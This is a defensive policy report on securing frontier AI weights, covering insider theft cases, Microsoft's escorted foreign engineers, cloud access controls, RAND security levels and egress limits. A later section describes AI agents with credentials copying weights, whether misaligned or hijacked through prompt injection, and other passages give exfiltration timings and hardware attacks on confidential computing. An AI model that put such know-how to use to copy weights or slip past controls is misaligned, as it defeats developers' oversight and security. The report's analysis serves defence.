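Weights are easier to protect than documents. Engineers read documents all day, so a company can't require a second person's approval each time they open one, but it can for copying a whole weight file, which hardly anyone needs to do. Weight files are also much larger. At a generous 100 kilobytes a page, Ding's 2,000 pages come to about 200 megabytes, one ten-thousandth of a two-terabyte model. A cap on outgoing data that made stealing the model impractical could still let his documents through unnoticed. These cases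 may therefore understate how well access controls would protect weights, since most of the losses involved material that is much harder to restrict.

### The cases that came to light

All five cases are known because something went wrong for the person involved. Ding appeared at a public event while still employed by Google. Alfozan allegedly left a recorder in a bag with his wallet, and members of the Mythos group showed a journalist what they could do. An intelligence service would try hardest to recruit a disciplined insider who stays in the job, copies little and tells nobody, and that person would not appear in a list of known cases.

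The known cases also overrepresent thieves who leave for a rival, because companies have good reason to check the logs of people who resign. Ding and Li both fit that pattern.

Investigators' priorities also affect which thefts become public. The FBI treats AI theft with foreign links as a national security matter, while xAI filed a civil suit against Li. Suppose 100 employees steal secrets from AI companies, 30 of them for someone abroad and 70 for a domestic rival or themselves. If investigators catch 30 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, the public learns of nine foreign-linked thefts and seven others. Foreign-linked thefts would then make up more than half of the known cases but only 30 percent of all thefts.

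The bias could also run the other way. Foreign services may train their recruits well enough to escape detection, and companies may quietly settle embarrassing cases whoever was behind them. Five cases are too few to show which effect is larger. They are better evidence of which methods work than of how common those methods are or what kind of person uses them.

### Thefts of frontier weights

As of December 2026, no company or government has publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights, by an insider or anyone else. The closest known cases are the two leaks that RAND counted, and both seem to have started with someone who had legitimate access. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and a copy was circulating publicly about a week later. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the company's January 2024 leak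 on an employee of an early customer.

In both leaks, the company had already let outsiders hold copies of the model files, so no one had to break into a data centre, and one recipient was enough to make the release permanent. A rule that kept the developer's own servers in the United States would not have helped, but letting recipients query the models without holding the files probably would have.

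No theft has been confirmed since then, which is somewhat reassuring. Criminals who wanted to sell a stolen model would have to advertise it, and a copy posted online would soon attract attention. But a government that stole one could run it in secret for years. Google took about 19 months to discover Ding's first uploads, even though it had the logs. If a weight theft took as long to discover, one from the summer of 2025 could still be unknown today.

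## Cloud operations: remote engineers and limits on what they can reach

For nearly a decade, Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The servers were in the United States, and the department allowed only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to handle the sensitive data on them. Microsoft worked around this rule by having Americans enter the engineers' commands. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, revealed the arrangement in July 2025.

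The systems held some of the government's most sensitive unclassified information, including material that directly supports military operations. The engineers updated firewalls, installed bug fixes and read logs to find faults. A server that stores model weights needs the same kind of maintenance.

### From engineer to escort to server

An engineer in China filed an online ticket to take on a job. An American "digital escort" with a security clearance picked up the ticket, and the two met on Microsoft Teams. The engineer briefly described the job and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the federal system. Because the engineer never logged in, a list of people with access would have shown only the escort's name.

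Many escorts could not tell what the commands did. Insight Global, a staffing company, advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour. The main requirement was a security clearance, and the advertisement listed specific technical skills as "nice to have". The company's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of exchanges a month with Microsoft's staff in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said an escort would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" actually did something malicious.

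The idea of an escort came from on-site maintenance. Federal guidelines let uncleared technicians work in a restricted office under supervision, but require the supervisor to be technically qualified. An unqualified escort in a server room might still notice a visitor pocketing a disk, but on a video call the escort can only watch the code, which they may not understand.

Microsoft said its global staff had no direct access to customer systems, escorts received training, and an American employee reviewed requests through an internal process called Lockbox. It also cited automated code reviews and other monitoring. Erickson thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and he said an escort provides a recording and a witness. Those are more useful for investigating an attack than for preventing one. An escort at Insight Global expected someone to catch a malicious update,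 but did not know whether that would happen before the update did damage. The delay would matter a great deal for model weights, because a developer cannot recall a copied file.

Cost was the main reason for the arrangement. Indy Crowley, who negotiated with officials for Microsoft, said the officials had suggested hiring US citizens to maintain the federal cloud, but that the labour would have made the move too expensive. He also argued that other suppliers could not show that only Americans had written their software. That is a reasonable point about software in general, but a supplier can test a new release before customers install it, while a command pasted into a live system takes effect immediately.

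Erickson saw no extra threat from colleagues who worked abroad. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that people in China would find it difficult to resist a direct request from the security services. The risk he describes depends on where the engineer lives, so a rule about the server's location does not reduce it. A rule about who holds the password reduces it only a little if that person types whatever the engineer sends.

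### What Microsoft told the Pentagon

Microsoft said it had disclosed the escort model to the government and that the government had approved it. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan, dated 28 February 2025, that the company submitted to the department's IT agency. In a passage on "Escorted Access" two-thirds of the way through, Microsoft wrote that screened operators would escort "non-screened personnel", but left out that these included foreign citizens working abroad. Nowhere in the plan did it mention China or foreign engineers, or disclose that the escorts could be a staffing company's contractors.

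The IT agency accepted the plan. John Sherman, a former Defense Department chief information officer, called this a case of not asking the vendor the perfect question. An official who read that some staff were unscreened could have asked who they were and where they worked. The agency also had at least one warning, from Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor who complained to a Defense Department hotline in 2024. The agency's inspector general interviewed him, closed the case and referred his information to management.

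Outside assessors were supposed to provide another check. Microsoft hired and paid Kratos to assess its compliance each year, as the federal process allows. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. A former Microsoft employee described the arrangement as paying for the desired outcome, which Kratos vehemently denied. Even if Kratos was impartial, its stated task was to determine whether Microsoft had documented its controls accurately. ProPublica could not establish whether Kratos's assessors knew that the unscreened staff included foreigners.

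Dudley and Burke (2026) report in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* that in late 2024 federal evaluators complained of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" for GCC High, another Microsoft cloud for sensitive government data. Microsoft had tried for years to explain how it protected information moving between servers. The reviewers still could not vouch for the system, but the government authorised it anyway. Access controls on a cloud are hard for outsiders to inspect, so an approval may show little more than that the paperwork was complete.

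The practice went beyond the Pentagon. ProPublica found that Microsoft used its global workforce, including staff in China, to work on a cloud for less sensitive data that served parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. Amazon and Oracle said they used no staff in China for federal customers. Google said it had no escort programme and that the people supporting its sensitive systems met the government's requirements on location, citizenship and clearance.

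### Where the new rules draw the line

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon systems within days of the first report. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an end to using "Chinese nationals" for this work, according to the Department of Defense's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems*. Microsoft had promised to remove engineers based in China, which is a limit on location rather than nationality.

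The department tightened its cloud security guide in September. Only "personnel from non-adversarial countries" could work on its systems, ProPublica reported, and vendors could not use staff based in China. Escorts had to be technically qualified in the system they were giving others access to. Providers had to keep logs that identified both the escort and the person escorted, including country of origin, and recorded the commands they ran and the settings they changed. Requiring qualified escorts addressed the main weakness, but it also removed much of the saving, because someone who can judge an engineer's commands could probably do a good part of the engineer's job.

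Escorting itself continued. Hegseth had written in July that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain the department's systems, but his office later told ProPublica that escorted foreigners might be an acceptable risk for infrastructure support, depending partly on their country of origin. They would be able to view systems but not operate them. ProPublica noted that engineers in India and the European Union had also worked on the department's cloud. An engineer with view-only access cannot run commands, but can still learn how the network is structured or recommend a harmful command to the person running them.

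In December 2025 Congress enacted a ban in the annual defence bill, but accounts disagree about whom it covers. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) says it covers people "physically located" in certain countries. Dudley and Burke (2025), in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*, say it covers anyone based in China and other adversarial countries. But GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a guide for contractors, describes a ban on citizens of those countries, even when an American supervises them. An earlier House proposal, Stefanik's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025), also used citizenship as its test.

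The table shows which of three people each version of the rules would bar from the work, leaving aside background checks.

| Rule | Chinese citizen in Seattle with a green card | American citizen in Shanghai | Indian citizen in Hyderabad, working through an escort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department's original rule | No | No | No, as Microsoft applied it |
| Guide of September 2025 | Unclear | Yes | No, if the escort is qualified |
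| Law of December 2025, if it depends on location | No | Yes | No |
| Law of December 2025, if it depends on citizenship | Yes | No | No |

The department appears to have gone further when it revised the guide on 30 June 2026. According to *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a commentary by the compliance consultancy InfusionPoints, the new version allows escorts only for physical visits, such as by cleaners and repair workers. On that reading, anyone who runs commands, connects remotely or views protected information must qualify in their own right, and the guide treats all of a provider's staff with system access as administrators. InfusionPoints sells help with these assessments, so it has an interest in a demanding interpretation. If that reading is right, the department no longer accepts that a second person can make up for an engineer's lack of clearance.

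Nobody has publicly linked a theft or an act of sabotage to the escorts. Hegseth ordered an outside audit and an investigation into whether engineers in China had put anything in the code. The Pentagon later said it could not comment on whether the investigation had found anything, according to ProPublica. The law required the secretary to brief congressional committees by 1 June 2026 and then annually for three years, according to Dudley and Burke's article, republished in Asia Times. Auditing past sessions would be laborious, because the Insight Global team alone would produce 3,600 exchanges a year at 300 a month, and a reviewer would need to understand each one better than many of the escorts did. The case is strong evidence that an outsider could get commands into a protected system, but it does not show how often anyone abused the opportunity.

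### One maintenance request, control by control

Suppose an AI developer stores its weights with a cloud provider in Virginia. A storage server begins to fail, and an engineer in Dublin takes the support ticket. Cloud providers have developed stricter ways to limit what their own operators can reach.

Under just-in-time access, the engineer has no standing rights to the server. He requests specific permissions for the job, a manager or an automated system approves the request, and the permissions expire after a set time. A thief who steals his password when no permissions are active gets very little. The control depends on the approver understanding the request and on the permissions being narrow. The time limit offers little protection to weights, because a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer two terabytes in about 27 minutes. Accounting firms test samples of these approvals for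 the security reports that providers show customers, but the providers pay for this work, as Microsoft paid Kratos.

The engineer must also record why he needs access. Google gives customers logs of its staff's access to their content, with a reason for each entry, so the developer can compare each entry with the fault it reported. A log does not block access as it happens, but it deters staff who expect someone to read it, provided they cannot alter or bypass the logging system. Customers cannot easily tell whether any entries are missing.

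Some cloud providers let the developer, as the customer, refuse an engineer access to its data. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, a different product from the internal Lockbox review, sends the customer a request when an engineer needs to see its data, and the request expires if nobody answers. This would let the developer stop an engineer who invented a fault to get at the weights. But Microsoft's documentation lists exceptions for emergencies such as major outages, for accidental exposure during work on the underlying platform, and for legal demands. The developer also has to judge each request from the provider's description. If its employee approves every request, the approval step is as weak a check as an unqualified escort.

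A developer that does not want to depend on the provider's approval process can hold the master encryption key on its own hardware. The provider stores the encrypted weights and the data key that decrypts them, but the data key is itself encrypted under that master key. To read the weights, the provider's system must send the developer's hardware a request to decrypt the data key. Google also lets customers refuse a request based on the reason given for it. The engineer in Dublin can then replace or copy the failing disk without being able to read the weights. As with other encryption of stored files, the protection ends when the model runs. Accredited laboratories test key-storage hardware against a federal standard, but they do not check whether the customer has set sensible rules for releasing keys.

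AWS Nitro, Amazon's system for running customers' virtual machines, has no operator login on its host machines. Amazon's staff manage the hosts through a fixed set of logged commands, none of which reads a customer's memory. Under this design, bribed or coerced operators cannot look at weights in use, whatever their location or nationality. The people who write and approve the host software still could, if they added a command that reads customer memory. NCC Group, a security company that Amazon hired, reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. A design review does not establish that every machine runs the approved software, and customers cannot inspect the hosts themselves.

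Confidential computing makes some of that inspection possible. Besides encrypting memory, the processor produces a signed measurement, a kind of fingerprint, of the software it has loaded. The developer's key server releases the key to the weights only if the fingerprint matches a version the developer has approved, so the weights stay locked if someone at the provider changes the software. The developer can trust the provider's operators less, but it must trust the chip's manufacturer and the code it approved. In 2023, Google researchers reviewed Intel's version with Intel's cooperation and found ten security flaws. Other researchers have since defeated several versions of confidential computing with physical access to the machine.

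The engineer can finish the repair under all six controls, and his nationality matters little to any of them. But each control requires trusting someone else instead, whether an approver, the log keeper, the key holder, the host software's developers or the chipmaker. A company that adopts these controls still has to decide who may fill those roles, and a government may reasonably care where those people live and who could coerce them.

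### Sovereign clouds

Some customers want both local servers and local staff. Providers sell them sovereign clouds, which keep data in one country or region and restrict who can operate the machines. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. Amazon says that only EU residents working in the EU operate this cloud, and that it will gradually shift to staff who are EU citizens. The cloud's identity and billing systems are separate from Amazon's global ones.

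Microsoft made a looser promise for its European cloud in June 2025, a month before the escort story. It said that staff living in Europe would approve and monitor remote sessions by engineers elsewhere, and that a tamper-evident log would record the sessions. This resembles digital escorting, with European residents in place of cleared Americans. It could work much better if the monitors are engineers who understand the commands, but living in Europe doesn't guarantee that they are.

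France's SecNumCloud standard also limits shareholders from outside the EU to 24 percent of a provider each and 39 percent together. S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls, met the standard in December 2025 with a service built on Google's technology. S3NS operates the machines and checks Google's updates before installing them, so Google's remote engineers have no login. But Google knows the software far better than S3NS does, so a well-hidden flaw in an update might get past S3NS's checks.

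Europeans want sovereign clouds largely because American law can force American companies to hand over data stored abroad, which is a separate risk from theft by insiders. The parts of a sovereign cloud that help against insider theft are its smaller staff and separate login systems, and a provider could offer both without moving any servers. Combining rules on access with rules on server location also has an advantage, because local police and courts can more easily investigate and punish local staff.

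### The stolen key of 2023

In 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They did not need a job at Microsoft or a server in any particular country to do this.

The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. When a user logs in to a Microsoft service, an identity system issues a token, a digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox. The hackers used their key to forge these tokens. The key should not have worked for government mail, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the mail system accept it for business and government accounts too.

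The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that the Trump administration later disbanded, reported in 2024 that Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused an outage. The board also found that the company still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained this one. The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023, about a month after it began, because its analysts had written their own alert for unusual access to mail. The alert used detailed logs that came only with a more expensive subscription.

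Most of the operator controls described above would not have helped. The hackers did not ask for maintenance access, so requiring approval for it would not have stopped them. Customer-held keys would probably have failed too, because the mail service decrypts messages for anyone with a valid token. Storing the signing key more securely and replacing it regularly might have prevented the attack, and using separate signing keys for each cloud could have contained it. An attacker with stolen credentials can bypass an access rule as easily as a location rule, unless the company protects the system that decides who is authorised.

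Sherman and Harry Coker, a former national cyber director, served on the board, and neither recalled any discussion of digital escorts. Coker later wondered whether escorting might help explain some past attacks but had no evidence that it contributed to this one.

### Researchers who need the weights

An AI company can apply much of this to its infrastructure staff. The people who replace disks, patch servers and repair networks don't need to read weights, and a developer that rents its machines can demand that its provider support customer-held keys and use hosts with no login. Confidential computing also suits a finished model that answers customers' prompts, because the software around it changes relatively rarely and the company can approve each version before the key server accepts it.

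Research access is harder to secure, because cloud controls protect a customer's data from the provider's operators, and a researcher is in effect the customer. Researchers retrain the model, alter parts of it and examine its internal calculations. They may be able to do this without downloading the weights, by submitting programs to a protected cluster, but those programs must still read the weights and could copy them elsewhere. Removing the operator login would not prevent this, and confidential computing would only confirm that the cluster was running the program the researcher submitted.

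A company would do better to let most experiments run without individual review inside a system that limits how much data can leave, and to save its qualified reviewers for the rare requests to move a whole weight file or change those limits. If a colleague had to approve every program and 300 researchers each submitted ten a day, five-minute reviews would take 250 hours a day, the full-time work of about 31 people. Five minutes is also little time to find a few hidden lines that copy data, and tired reviewers would soon approve programs they did not understand, as the escorts did with the commands they pasted in.

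## Threat analyses: which routes to the weights run through people

A threat analysis tries to list every way a thief could reach the weights and to judge which attackers could manage each one. The usual starting point for AI models is RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Anthropic and an industry task force both use its scale of security levels.

### RAND's 38 methods of attack

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and then listed 38 methods that would bring a thief closer to the weights. It included a method if it found a real attack using it, if most of the experts who commented thought the method likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases.

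RAND grouped the methods into nine categories by technique. The table instead sorts them by what the attacker mainly needs. This sorting is a judgement, and some methods could go in more than one row.

| Main requirement | Examples from RAND's list | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| An insider | Bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate, a vendor with access to information | 6 |
| Stolen credentials or keys | Tricking staff, cracking passwords, using exposed credentials | 5 |
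| A flaw in software, equipment or configuration | Unpatched software, backdoors, a supplier's compromised code, a forgotten copy of the weights | 15 |
| Physical presence or nearby equipment | Break-ins, planted devices, wiretaps, signals that leak from machines, military takeover | 10 |
| Only the ability to query the model | Distillation and similar ways of imitating a model | 2 |

Eleven of the 38 methods depend directly on a person with access or on stolen credentials. A rule about server location could address at most the ten that need physical presence. But the largest group exploits flaws, which an attacker can do from any country without being on any access list. The case for access-based rules therefore holds only if "who can copy the weights" includes people the company never approved. Checking employees' passports or permissions does not fix a vulnerable server, but running less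 software near the weights leaves fewer flaws to find.

Real attacks often combine several routes. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a password-manager company, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years, but the employee had not installed it.

The misuse of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 seems to have been similar, involving insiders, a flaw and a credential. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key, which lets software query a model. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, but the route had been open for several weeks.

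The number of methods in a row does not indicate how often thieves use them. RAND scored each method from 1 to 5 for the likelihood that a single operation could carry it out against an average technology company with basic security. The scores are rough averages of expert opinion. The experts largely agreed about digital attacks but differed widely about spies, suppliers and physical break-ins, so the estimates are least reliable for the methods that matter most in choosing between rules about people and rules about place. The experts did generally agree that insiders are a significant source of risk.

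Nobody has good data on how often each attack method is used. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The six insider methods could account for most attempts to steal weights, or for very few. In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) defined unauthorised copying of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident". A law that made companies report such incidents would produce the first official counts, though only of thefts that the companies noticed.

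### Five security levels

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system could probably withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, and the table lists some of what each level adds.

| Level | Attackers | Access measures | Site measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs | A cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate efforts | Monitoring of all copies of the weights | Guards and restricted visits |
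| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, interfaces that resist copying | Sweeps for intruders and hidden devices |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing | No devices near the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network | Supervision of everyone who enters |

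RAND's security levels first address insiders at SL3, so a company can meet SL2 without defending against its own staff, even though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. RAND's summaries of the levels do not mention nationality or the country where the servers are. However, SL5 requires protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information, and American security clearances normally go only to citizens.

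The experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's compromise is to let more people work with the weights, but only through copy-resistant interfaces.

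Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes that a foreign government acts in secret. But RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in a country whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. This counts against the strong argument for access-based rules, because a government that can send soldiers or police into a data centre can get the weights without anyone's login.

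### The draft standard for Security Level 5

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* later proposed a national effort to reach it. Meanwhile, a non-profit task force began writing a standard, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

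Under the draft, a company does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Within this network, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", which run only code the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers may not program interactively inside an enclave, but they can run less thoroughly reviewed experiments elsewhere on the isolated network and send requests to the enclave through a controlled interface. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and larger transfers must go on encrypted disks.

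The draft assigns each position one of five sensitivity levels based on what the person in it can access. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form. Employees at the third level must report foreign contacts, those at the fourth must also give notice of travel, and those at the fifth accept restrictions after they leave. Only people at the fifth level may enter the secure area without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times.

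These tiers are based on access rather than nationality, but nationality could still become a criterion again. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private employers cannot vet people as thoroughly as a government can and may need official help to screen for foreign agents. If that help meant security clearances, most foreign researchers would lose the most sensitive jobs.

The draft also ties each enclave to a single building, which must meet much of the American intelligence community's standard for secure rooms. It needs shielding against leaking radio signals and double-door entrances that admit only authorised people. The isolated network can span several sites, including an office in San Francisco, but the authors are unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the most capable states. If nobody can, companies might be unable to train one model across distant data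 centres. Access control at this level of security therefore depends partly on the building, but the draft does not specify which country it must be in.

### What AI companies promise

The draft's acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. Their help does not commit their companies to the standard.

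Anthropic (2026) keeps a change log for its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. In October 2024, the company planned to remove standing high-level access to weights, grant access only temporarily and with an employee's approval, and plant fake weights to catch intruders. These measures were part of the ASL-3 standard, which Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025).

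That same month, Anthropic narrowed what the standard had to withstand. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The policy defined an insider as sophisticated if they had standing access to systems that process the weights, or could request temporary access. On a literal reading, this could include some employees of the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models. Anthropic may still have had controls on sophisticated insiders, who were the people best placed to copy the weights, but it did not claim those controls were sufficient.

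Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4. It also recommends controls on employees and contractors, including the chief executive, so that even a malicious insider with the highest access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally, but it promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to work towards stronger ones.

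Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done less on the corresponding physical security. Anthropic (2026) added goals for securing data centres to its safety roadmap because it is building more of its own. It also acknowledges that it cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

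Google DeepMind's September 2025 safety framework recommended RAND security levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on the dangerous capability. OpenAI set its own standards in its April 2025 framework, which required a list of security controls for models with "High" capability. OpenAI said it would halt development of a model with "Critical" capability until it had specified adequate controls.

These are all companies' own accounts of their plans. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 task force estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The estimate was a personal impression and is now 18 months old, but it suggests that most companies were only beginning to defend seriously against insiders.

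### Limiting how much data can leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. It slows theft of the weights because the weight file is large. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, a thief with full use of a 1-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, the same copy would take 200 days.

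The limit applies to American and foreign administrators, and to outsiders who break in through a software flaw, so it covers more of RAND's methods than any form of staff screening. It also gives the company time to notice the theft, but only if someone is looking. Google took nearly three times as long to discover Ding's first uploads as this thief would need to finish.

The thief can also finish sooner by storing each weight less precisely. This often does only modest damage to a model and could shrink the file to a quarter of its size, which would cut the theft to 50 days. If the company applied the limit separately to each of four exits, the thief could use all of them and finish in less than two weeks. A limit of 1 gigabyte a day across all exits would stretch the theft of the full file to about five and a half years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

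A limit that strict would interfere with legitimate work. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both could be right about different systems. If a token takes up about four bytes, 10 gigabytes is 2.5 billion tokens, which may be plenty for a research group but too little for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what people need, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

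Network limits don't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, and a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. Stricter limits give a thief more reason to steal the weights in person.

### Fewer people and a second approval

Two-party authorisation requires a second person's approval for any sensitive action, such as copying the weights. We can calculate how this requirement interacts with the number of people who have access by assuming that each person independently has a 0.1 percent chance of being compromised in a given year, whether by bribery, blackmail or a stolen login.

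The chance that none of the 1,000 people with access is compromised is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one compromise is about 63 percent. The last column of the table gives the chance that at least two people are compromised in the same year, the minimum a thief needs under two-party authorisation.

| People with access | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
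|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |

Two-party authorisation alone still leaves a 26 percent risk with 1,000 people, but only about one in 840 with 50. The real figures could be far higher or lower, because nobody knows each person's yearly risk. Comparing the rows is more useful than relying on any single percentage, but the comparison holds only if each person's risk is independent of the others', and there are several reasons it may not be.

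One attack can compromise many accounts, as with Microsoft's stolen signing key. Suppose there is a 1 percent yearly chance that someone breaks the company's login system and can impersonate any two employees. The risk with 50 people then rises from 0.12 percent to about 1.1 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the login system. The company would gain more by protecting that system than by removing another ten people from the list.

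The second person may also approve a request without understanding it, as many of Microsoft's escorts did. If a compromised employee could get a colleague's approval half the time, the risk would be about 2.5 percent, or about 20 times the figure in the table. Separating the two roles would help. For example, someone from another team could approve the copy after checking its purpose and destination.

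Attackers also choose their targets. When a company cuts its access list from 1,000 people to 50, each of the 50 becomes more valuable to a foreign intelligence service. If the service shifted all its effort to them and raised each person's yearly chance of being compromised to 2 percent, the chance of at least one compromise in a year would be 64 percent, about the same as before. This case is extreme because many attacks are opportunistic and 50 people are easier to protect than 1,000. But the added risk to each person is a reason to combine a short list with close monitoring and a second approval.

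### AI agents with credentials

Access lists can include AI agents as well as people. These agents are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and companies now give them credentials so that they can write code, run experiments and manage computers. An agent that can read the weight storage could copy the weights, either because its own goals have gone wrong or because an attacker has taken control of it.

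Thiergart and colleagues class such models as a distinct kind of insider threat, although their first draft has no measures specific to misaligned AI. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. Anthropic has not made public how much its agents can reach. In a follow-up to an August 2026 request for information, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered the question of which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

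Nationality rules do not cover AI agents, which have no citizenship, residence or visa. Export law can still apply to the people who direct an agent or receive what it produces. But an attacker abroad might control an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or file that it reads, and the company's logs would then show an approved agent working for an approved American employee. A rule about server location would not help either, because the agent may already be running in the right data centre. The draft standard requires companies to screen incoming data for such attacks, but acknowledges that current methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

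Agents are also less independent of one another than people are. A thousand agents running on the same model share its weaknesses, so instructions that hijack one will probably hijack many others. For the same reason, a second agent built on that model is a poor choice to approve the first one's requests. A human approver avoids this problem but could not keep up with thousands of requests a day.

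Agents, like most researchers, rarely need to read the weight file, so companies can avoid most of those requests by withholding permission to read it. The draft standard requires experiments that AI models write and carry out to run in confined environments outside the weight enclaves.

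## Physical and legal risks that depend on server location

Withholding read permission from AI agents and most staff protects the weights against misuse of a login, but some threats don't require a login. Anyone with physical access to the server can attack its hardware. The host country's government can pressure local staff or seize the equipment, a war can destroy the building, and a dishonest owner can ship the chips elsewhere. These risks are the strongest evidence that location still matters even when a company controls access.

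However, these risks threaten different things. The table gives a judgement of what could be lost to each one, and whether the risk would remain if nobody at the site had a login or a decryption key.

| Risk | Theft of weights | Loss of service | Misuse of computing power | Remains without authorised people on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the hardware | Yes | Possible | Unlikely | Yes, if someone can reach the machine |
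| Pressure or seizure by the host government | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| War damage | Unlikely | Yes | No | Yes |
| Diversion of chips | Only by giving a thief somewhere to run a stolen model | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |

### Attacks on the hardware

Confidential computing should make server location matter less, because it stops the machine's operator from reading weights while they are in use. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that confidential computing on Nvidia's current systems protects the weights in the main processor's memory, in the memory of the graphics chips (GPUs) that run the model, and on the links between them.

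In 2025 academic researchers published three attacks on this kind of protection: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each uses a device placed between a processor and its memory to capture data. The first two worked only with an older type of memory, SecurityWeek reports, but TEE.fail also works against the latest confidential-computing products from Intel and AMD. It exploits deterministic encryption, in which the same data in the same place always produces the same scrambled result. An attacker who watches for long enough can match scrambled values to their originals. The researchers recovered secret signing keys this way, even with AMD's extra protection switched on, according to The Hacker News (2025).

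Stolen signing keys threaten weights more than a few leaked fragments of memory do, because a machine unlocks the weights by presenting signed proof of its software. Nvidia's GPU protection relies on the main processor for part of that proof, and TEE.fail showed that the protection can be broken. An attacker who can forge the proof might get the key server to send the decryption key to an unprotected machine. The developer could limit this danger by accepting proofs only from machines it has registered, but an attacker at the site may have access to one of them.

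The manufacturers do not promise to stop such attacks. After TEE.fail, Intel (2025) said it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope, and AMD said it had no plans to provide a fix. The researchers recommended software countermeasures, which would probably be expensive. Some academic work also excludes certain physical attacks. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for proving facts about a model to outsiders, assumes that nobody taps the memory connections or swaps the GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, leaves out attackers who open a chip's package to probe the connections inside.

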